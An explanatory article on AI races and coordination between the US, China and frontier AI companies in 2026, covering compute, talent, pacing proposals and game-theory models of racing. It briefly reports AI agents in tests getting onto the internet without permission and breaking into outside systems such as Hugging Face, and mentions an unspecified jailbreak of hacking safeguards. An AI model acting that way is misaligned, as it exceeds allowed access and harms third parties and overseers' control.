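# Coordination and competition over frontier AI between countries and AI companies

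## Who is competing, and what coordination means

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and both countries' governments treat AI as a source of national power. Competition becomes a race when each side speeds up, or spends less on safety, because it expects a rival to get ahead. Coordination is any arrangement by which rivals adjust their actions to one another's, from passing on warnings to accepting limits that outsiders can check. Rivals can race and coordinate at the same time, as they did in 2026. Politicians, company heads and researchers disagree about which of the two to favor, and some want the most advanced work to stop altogether.

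### The companies and the states

Five American laboratories matter most. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees and led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis is chairman of Google DeepMind. Meta, which owns Facebook, has an AI division, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Nvidia designs most of the chips on which the industry trains its models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with calls to slow AI development. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language analysis, points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia.

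The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent. Their staffs are small by American standards. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them.

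Neither the American nor the Chinese government is a single actor. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The administration has officially called AI "super intelligence" since September; elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability. The task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Individual American states have so far done most of the regulating (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Qian warns against reading Beijing's policy documents as a record of what Chinese firms can do. Those firms have little incentive even to exchange data with one another.

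Several other states have leverage over the leaders without having a frontier developer of their own. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory used with them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The European Union writes binding rules for AI sold in its market. Britain runs a government institute that tests American models before release.

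### What they compete over

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training uses an enormous number of arithmetical operations to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. More operations have generally given better models. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, stresses that each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute. If each step took ten times the compute of the last, to use an illustrative figure, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would fall short by about 0.3 of a step, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. The analysis infers that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. By the same arithmetic, a policy meant to hold China back has to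 reduce its compute by a large factor, because a modest cut would have little effect.

Compute comes from chips, which are scarce physical goods made in a handful of factories. Governments can therefore restrict them with export controls, laws that require a licence to sell or transfer specified technology abroad. Qian considers the volume of advanced chips and memory the limiting factor on computing power, with China far behind on both. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it. Cheap power can help a company run less efficient chips, but it cannot replace better ones.

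According to Qian, data matters less than people often suppose. Laboratories in both countries draw on largely the same internet for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Effort has shifted to post-training, which builds particular skills with specialised data and rewards for good answers. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis analysts that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

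Skilled AI researchers are scarce. They decide which experiments get compute, and they take what they have learned with them when they change employers. Qian found that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This count challenges the belief, encouraged by well-known returnees such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, that China is winning its people back. Salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those in the United States, and a shortage of compute leaves researchers there less free to try new ideas.

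A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without buying the chips or doing the years of work behind it. Anthropic gave protecting its weights as a main reason for delaying its next model, in a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Companies can also benefit from a rival's work without stealing its weights. They can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, and they can learn from published papers and gossip. ChinaTalk compares all this to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. It puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow in this way. The second figure deserves much less confidence than the first because it depends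 on a scenario that nobody has observed.

Automated AI research might turn a lead of six or seven months, which would be minor in most industries, into a major advantage. If AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors, better models produce faster progress, which produces better models. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a rival six months behind has a model about 70% as capable as the leader's. If automation shortens the doubling time to three months, the same delay leaves the rival with a model a quarter as capable. This example assumes that the rival stays exactly six months behind and that research speeds up that much. Leaks could shrink the delay, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow the loop.

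How far AI has come in improving itself is disputed. Amodei (2026) asserts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. According to an explainer in the newspaper Business Standard, OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening, but that its agents complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. These are companies' descriptions of their own internal work, and outsiders have had few ways to check them.

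Whoever holds a lead can also use it for what Amodei calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The passage that StanislavKrym quotes calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between a ninth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If so, no lead that anyone now claims would be long enough, and the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

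The argument became urgent in 2026 because of what existing models did. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had got onto the internet without permission and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests. In September Amodei publicly called for slower progress. He had thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him within days, according to Business Standard. Heads of rival companies had not previously called in this way for their industry to slow down while its products were selling.

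### Three contests under one name

Talk of "the AI race" usually runs together three contests, with different players and different remedies.

AI companies compete for customers, capital and researchers, and a company that slows down alone may lose all three to a rival that does not. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also raise standards. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates everyone. His evidence is his own recollection, and it concerns practices that help with hiring. A long delay to a flagship model would be a different kind of sacrifice. The obvious remedy would be for the companies to slow down together, but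 an agreement among competitors to restrict what they make could count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

The United States and China compete for military and economic power, and no competition authority stands in the way of a deal between them. But there is no agreed idea of how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and found no clear answer. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts regard both American positions, slowing down and rejecting a moratorium, as ways of containing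 China. The Global Times has an obvious interest in that reading, but there is some basis for it, since Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible and supports export controls for that purpose.

Governments also struggle with their own companies over who sets the pace. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials were worried about a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards limiting Fable's use for hacking. Amazon had found it, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control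 on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

The department lifted the order on 30 June, and the two sides entered what Bove (2026) calls "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. According to Gold, OpenAI objected to making this process a long-term default.

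In June the government was imposing limits and a company complained. By September company heads were asking for limits, and Johnson was saying that the industry could regulate itself. They seem to disagree less about how fast AI should advance than about who decides. In its June statement, Anthropic had already accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent procedure.

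These contests overlap, but settling one does not settle the others. A pact among the American laboratories would not bind the Chinese company DeepSeek. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not ease the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. A licensing law would determine who may approve a model, but not how fast anyone should build the next one.

### Six steps of coordination

"Cooperation on AI" can mean anything from a dinner to a treaty with inspectors. Arms control and older industries provide examples of six forms of cooperation, each more binding than the one before.

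1. Talking. Rivals explain their positions and owe each other nothing afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969, and agreed no limit on any weapon until May 1972.
2. Sharing information and warnings. Each side passes on facts that it might have kept to itself, but stays free to build what it likes. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.
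3. Common standards. Rivals agree how to do the work safely, without capping how much they do or how fast. States set shared rules for civil aircraft through the International Civil Aviation Organization, and a state that departs from one has to notify the others.
4. Limits that each side promises. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons and provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret programme regardless.
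5. Limits that others can verify. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and watched the destruction of the missiles.
6. Limits with penalties. In the European Union's carbon market, a company that emits more than its permits allow pays a fine for every excess tonne, and still has to hand over the missing permits.

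The steps measure how firmly an arrangement binds, not how much it covers. A verified limit achieves little if nobody wanted to build the thing it limits. Restraint by one company alone is not on the scale. Anthropic's six-week delay becomes coordination only if a rival adjusts its plans in response.

Most of what the two governments and the laboratories had agreed by December 2026 belongs on the lower steps. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September is at step 2. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the administration and six companies, is harder to place because it combines step 3 with parts of step 5. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the parties set on 3 December: an external auditor for each company by the end of the month, and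 minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance by the same January date. However, each company hires its own auditor, and none of the published milestones limits how capable a model may become or how fast.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators raise a similar difficulty, because they have begun work but the shared limit they would verify does not yet exist. These evaluators are outside safety assessors with employee-like access to a laboratory. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, and regards it as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

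## Why rivals race even when both would prefer not to

Some of the people who would have to accept a shared limit say they want one. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if both sides would prefer it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers more than one answer, and the answers call for different remedies.

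### Dilemmas and stag hunts

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whether the other informs or keeps quiet. So both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. If AI development is like this, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Being certain that the rival will hold back doesn't change this, because a rival that holds back is easier to beat. The developers would stop racing only if the payoffs changed, for example through a penalty for racing.

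The stag hunt, or assurance game, comes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so a hunter stays if he trusts the other to stay and leaves if he doesn't. Both staying and both leaving are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by being the only one to change. In a game like this, AI developers could hold back without penalty if each had good reason to expect the others to do the same. Without that expectation, they could end up in a race that none of them wanted.

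In the study of international politics, a security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. An arms race can then start between states that only want to protect themselves. The danger is greatest when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Telling them apart is especially hard with AI, because a data center that trains a model to repair flaws in a country's own software can also train one to exploit flaws in someone else's.

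States also misjudge each other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the Manhattan Project's preference for speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress on its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. If the same fear drives Washington and Beijing, each will see the other's data centers and chip policies as preparations for dominance, and knowing more about each other's aims and progress might calm both.

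### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable developers each choose between restraint and racing. A developer that races alone wins a prize of 10 and the other gets 0. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. If either or both race, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each side loses 20 and neither gets a prize. A developer racing against a restrained rival therefore has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. If both choose restraint, each gets 5 with no risk of disaster.

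| One developer's choice | Its rival's choice | Expected payoff to the first developer | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Restrain | 10 − 30p | 7 | 1 |
| Restrain | Restrain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Race | Race | 5 − 25p | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Restrain | Race | −20p | −2 | −6 |

With a 10% chance of disaster, a developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (7 rather than 5) or races (2.5 rather than −2). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 2.5 when both could have had 5 by holding back. At 30%, racing against a restrained rival yields only 1, so a developer that expects restraint prefers to hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, and lose 2.5 rather than 6. The game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster, p, passes 1/6 (about 17%), where the payoff from racing against a restrained rival, 10 − 30p, equals the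 5 from mutual restraint.

In the stag hunt, the obstacle is a lack of trust. Restraint has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the rival will hold back exceeds (1 − p)/(5p). That threshold is 80% when p is 0.2, 47% when p is 0.3 and 20% when p is 0.5. So the more dangerous both sides think the race is, the less they need to trust each other.

Rivals who disagree about p expect different payoffs from racing. If one developer puts the risk at 30% and its rival puts it at 10%, the rival will race whatever the other does. The worried developer can predict this, so its best reply is to race too, even though it expects to end up worse off. Both will also race if the rival is just as worried but the first developer doesn't know it. Evidence about the danger could therefore be more effective than a promise at preventing a race, if it persuades both sides and each knows that the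 other is persuaded.

A worse disaster would not get rid of the bad equilibrium. If a player's rival is going to race anyway, the disaster is equally likely and equally severe whether or not the player joins in, so it doesn't affect the player's choice. The player races because it would get a share of the prize if things go well, and nothing if it held back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same outcome in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), where a large advantage for the winner leads the players to deploy early however big the shared catastrophe is.

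If the harm fell only on the racer, a developer that held back and lost would get 0 instead of sharing in the disaster, and above p = 0.2 racing would be a mistake whatever the rival did. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models an AI race over many rounds, assumes that developers who ignore safety procedures bear the risk themselves. That assumption suits a product failure that ruins one company's reputation, but not a loss of control over a very capable system, which would hurt careful developers too.

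The example is simplified to two sides, two options and one round. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the danger is the same whether one side races or both do. Restraint carries no risk in the example, which ignores the dangers of existing models. The numbers are also invented, and different ones could change the game. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt at a risk of about 0.5%.

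### Racing to the Precipice

In practice, developers choose how careful to be, not just whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

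The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards another team's success as no better than a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, because the difference matters only if the AI works. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The remaining risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

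More teams make the race more dangerous. In a field of five, a team that cuts corners on safety wins only a fifth of the time, so its carelessness usually has no effect on whether disaster strikes. But cutting corners gives it as large an edge as it would in a smaller field.

Knowing about capabilities adds to the danger too. A team that knows its own capability is low makes up for it by taking fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to drop its own precautions and overtake. If the top two teams are equally capable, they therefore take almost no precautions. With μ set to 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

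| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Both results have exceptions. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity and μ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. For two teams with enmity at 0.25 and μ at 0.5, the risk is 42% with public capabilities and 73% with private ones. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing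 discoveries or merging rival projects.

In the model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this for two competing states by adding a parameter, m, for how decisive a lead is. A state whose performance is 0.5 ahead wins about 62% of the time when m is 1, and over 99% when m is 10. In their model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Unless the race is highly decisive, public information is also less risky than private information, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

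The warning about knowing too much therefore applies mainly to races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such races when a new technology refines an existing one. Frontier models arguably fit this description, since they have improved fairly predictably with more compute.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, presumably because a bitter rival that is far behind has more reason to gamble.

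*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms increases the share devoted to speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. According to the paper, consolidation can help in some settings. But it would also leave fewer firms in control of a dangerous technology, a drawback that is easy to leave out of a measure of disaster risk.

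### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, looked for features of a race that outsiders or the developers could change. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, while continuing to compete on everything else. They find it likelier under five conditions:

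- developers are more confident that others will cooperate;
- mutual cooperation pays more;
- being the only one to cooperate costs less;
- taking advantage of a cooperative rival pays less;
- a race that everyone joins pays less.

In the worked example, the trust threshold corresponds to confidence, and the four payoffs correspond to the other conditions. With p at 0.1, a penalty between 2 and 4.5 on any developer that races turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice only for a developer that trusts its rival enough to show restraint too. A penalty above 4.5 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

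Drug companies also hurry to be first to market, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make a company pay for unsafe products. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay.

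Self-regulation can partly fill the gap, with mixed results. In the United States, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

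Developers rarely decide just once whether to race. A developer can slow down this month, see what its rivals do and speed up again. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is generally easier when a game repeats, because players have time to build trust and reason to fear retaliation. One-round examples therefore tend to be too pessimistic. But very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a one-round game, because a developer that fell behind might never get the chance to retaliate.

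*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment and see each other's progress immediately. Safety advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety work can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood stays the same or rises as the gap widens. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value it has in the model.

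Suppose that top speed is 1, safety advances at half that speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last. If it is above 1, pacing can last, but a perpetual race cannot. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

The middle range is a stag hunt. With a hazard of 0.9 and the paper's discount rate, each firm's payoff is 0.40 if both pace themselves and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced immediately.

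Below the lower cutoff, the two firms face no dilemma. They earn more when both race than when both pace, because in this model a disaster costs them only their profits, and losses to everyone else don't affect their payoffs. Such firms would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, so a government that wanted restraint would have to impose it.

Above that cutoff, firms that start level, with safety keeping up with capability, can sustain pacing by threatening to race if the other side does. Neither can cheat unseen, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears. But Fudenberg and Koh find that this can fail in two ways. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. And if firms can hide new models before release, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of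 risk, pacing then survives only if the delay before release is short enough, which is one argument for giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Faster detection of a rival's stop usually helps, but it can backfire at moderate trust because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. This result concerns knowledge of whether a rival has stopped, whereas *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, concerns knowledge of how capable the rival is. An arrangement that revealed whether a firm had stopped but not how capable it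 was would avoid much of the danger in the Armstrong paper, though an inspector may find it hard to confirm a pause without learning what has been paused.

### More players, talk and shared prizes

Two-player models make trust look easier than it is among several rivals. If each of four rivals has a 90% chance of keeping to a pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four do so is only 66%.

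Rivals in real races can talk to each other, but this helps less than one might hope. At p = 0.3, a developer that secretly intends to race still gains if its rival holds back, since it then expects 1 instead of −2.5. It would therefore also claim to favor restraint, so what Hassabis and Amodei said in January cannot settle which game their companies are in. An act that sets a developer back in the race is better evidence than talk. Anthropic's six-week delay would be a strange choice for a company set on racing, unless it had another reason to wait, and Anthropic did say it was protecting its model weights.

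The largest assumption in most of these models is that coming first is worth a great deal. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do well, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can even make firms wait too long, each hoping that another will risk trying a new system first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a country's own interest, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

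Suppose the prize in the worked example is split more evenly, so that a sole racer gets 6 and the loser 4, instead of 10 and 0. The prisoner's dilemma then ends at a risk of about 4% instead of 17%, and at p = 0.3 a developer needs only 9% confidence in its rival's restraint instead of 47%. Each side bases its choice on the division it expects. The EA Forum's *AI race*, a wiki entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, warns that leaders may make cooperation harder by describing AI as a winner-take-all contest.

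## The case for winning first: the American position

If AI is winner-take-all, the obvious conclusion is that a country should try to win. No government has drawn that conclusion more openly than the American one. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, opens with President Trump's statement that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

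The argument behind the slogan deserves a hearing in its strongest form, which has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it decisive economic and military power.
2. Rivals, above all China, will keep going whatever the United States does.
3. The United States is ahead and can stay ahead.
4. A leader can afford to be careful and can bargain from strength, while a state that is behind can do neither.

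If all four premises are true, American restraint would not stop anyone from building the most powerful systems. It would only make China more likely to build them first and decide how safe they need to be. Some of the argument's best-known supporters are themselves very worried about AI. They need the fourth premise most, because the other three explain why they should want to win, and only the fourth gives them a reason to think that winning ends well.

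### Who holds it, and in what form

The government's version is mostly about markets. The Action Plan's central claim, which the think tank CNAS excerpts and annotates in *Noteworthy* (2025), is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that the United States must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Neither claim depends on superintelligence.

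Vice President JD Vance outlined the administration's approach at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where he came to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that building power plants and chip factories would win the future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. He added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window", a line that Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

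The older and more dramatic version comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, in a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he argues that AI that matches human researchers will speed up AI research, leading to vastly superhuman systems about a year later. These will accelerate every field of science and technology, which will give their owner a decisive military advantage. China is still in contention, and if it came first it might set up a totalitarian order that nobody could overthrow. He concludes that the United States has to lead. Aschenbrenner is far more alarmed than Vance about the technology itself. He calls control of much smarter systems an unsolved problem and thinks failure "could easily be catastrophic". He also has a financial stake in his forecast, since according to Aalborg University he founded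 an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

Trump has repeatedly said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026). When the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown in September 2026, he and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Later that month he said the country was not going to put on the brakes.

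By November he sounded a little more open to rules. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He had already backed the voluntary White House accord, so he seems to object to international rules and to anything that slows development, and he might accept moderate domestic rules.

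Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is tougher on China than the president. He spent months pushing for tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips, while other advisers were wary of commercial warfare and Trump was courting Xi Jinping. Bessent won the argument hours before they left for Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

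This dispute comes from the two definitions of winning. If winning means having the largest market share, selling chips to China looks attractive, and Nvidia long argued that sales would keep China dependent. But selling them looks reckless if the goal is to reach superintelligence first. An administration that talks about "winning" without settling which it means will tend to allow some sales and block others.

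### Policies at home and among allies

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced online by AGORA, turns this argument into policy. Trump had already revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. The plan directs federal agencies to repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to consider limiting AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. It also orders a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case they burden innovation.

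According to the plan, American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The plan would therefore speed up construction by exempting many data centers from full environmental review, issuing other permits faster and opening federal land to builders. It also supports safety research into how models work and how to control them. It backs testing frontier models for national security risks, but nothing in these passages would require a company to delay a model.

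Public opinion is a weak point. NDTV cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. The Democrats, many of whom want stricter rules, won the midterm elections in November 2026. That June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centers until Congress passed safeguards, but it has not become law.

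The plan's main foreign measure is a programme to export American AI as a complete package of chips, models, software, applications and standards. Groups of companies submit proposals to the Commerce Department, and other agencies, including government lenders, help close the deals. Any country willing to join "America's AI alliance" can buy the package. The reasoning is that countries which cannot get American systems will buy Chinese ones and come to depend on them. Trump signed an executive order on these exports on the day the plan came out.

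In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition that coordinates AI supply among friendly countries and against a rival. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Its declaration covers the whole supply chain, from minerals to chips to data centers, but is not legally binding. Vance's Paris speech helps to show why Washington wanted the coalition. In a passage that Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reproduces, he claimed that the United States had every component of AI, but the first one he named was semiconductor *design*. The United States relies on allies to manufacture the chips, and they could, in principle, refuse to cooperate.

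### Testing the premises

The market version of the first premise is plausible but modest. Leading in AI would surely help American companies and the American military, but it isn't clear that the lead would be decisive, or who has it now. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts the United States ahead on capital and compute, and China ahead on open-source models, power generation, public support and the use of AI in government and industry. A country has good reason to compete in a contest like this, but the contest has no end point, so a delay of a few months would hardly be a national defeat.

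In Aschenbrenner's version, those months would matter if progress became fast enough. He compares the advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with much better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. Suppose the coalition was 20 years ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal rate. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth five years. For it to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be forty times the normal rate, and the leader would still have to turn its inventions into working weapons.

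Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what such a system could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive.

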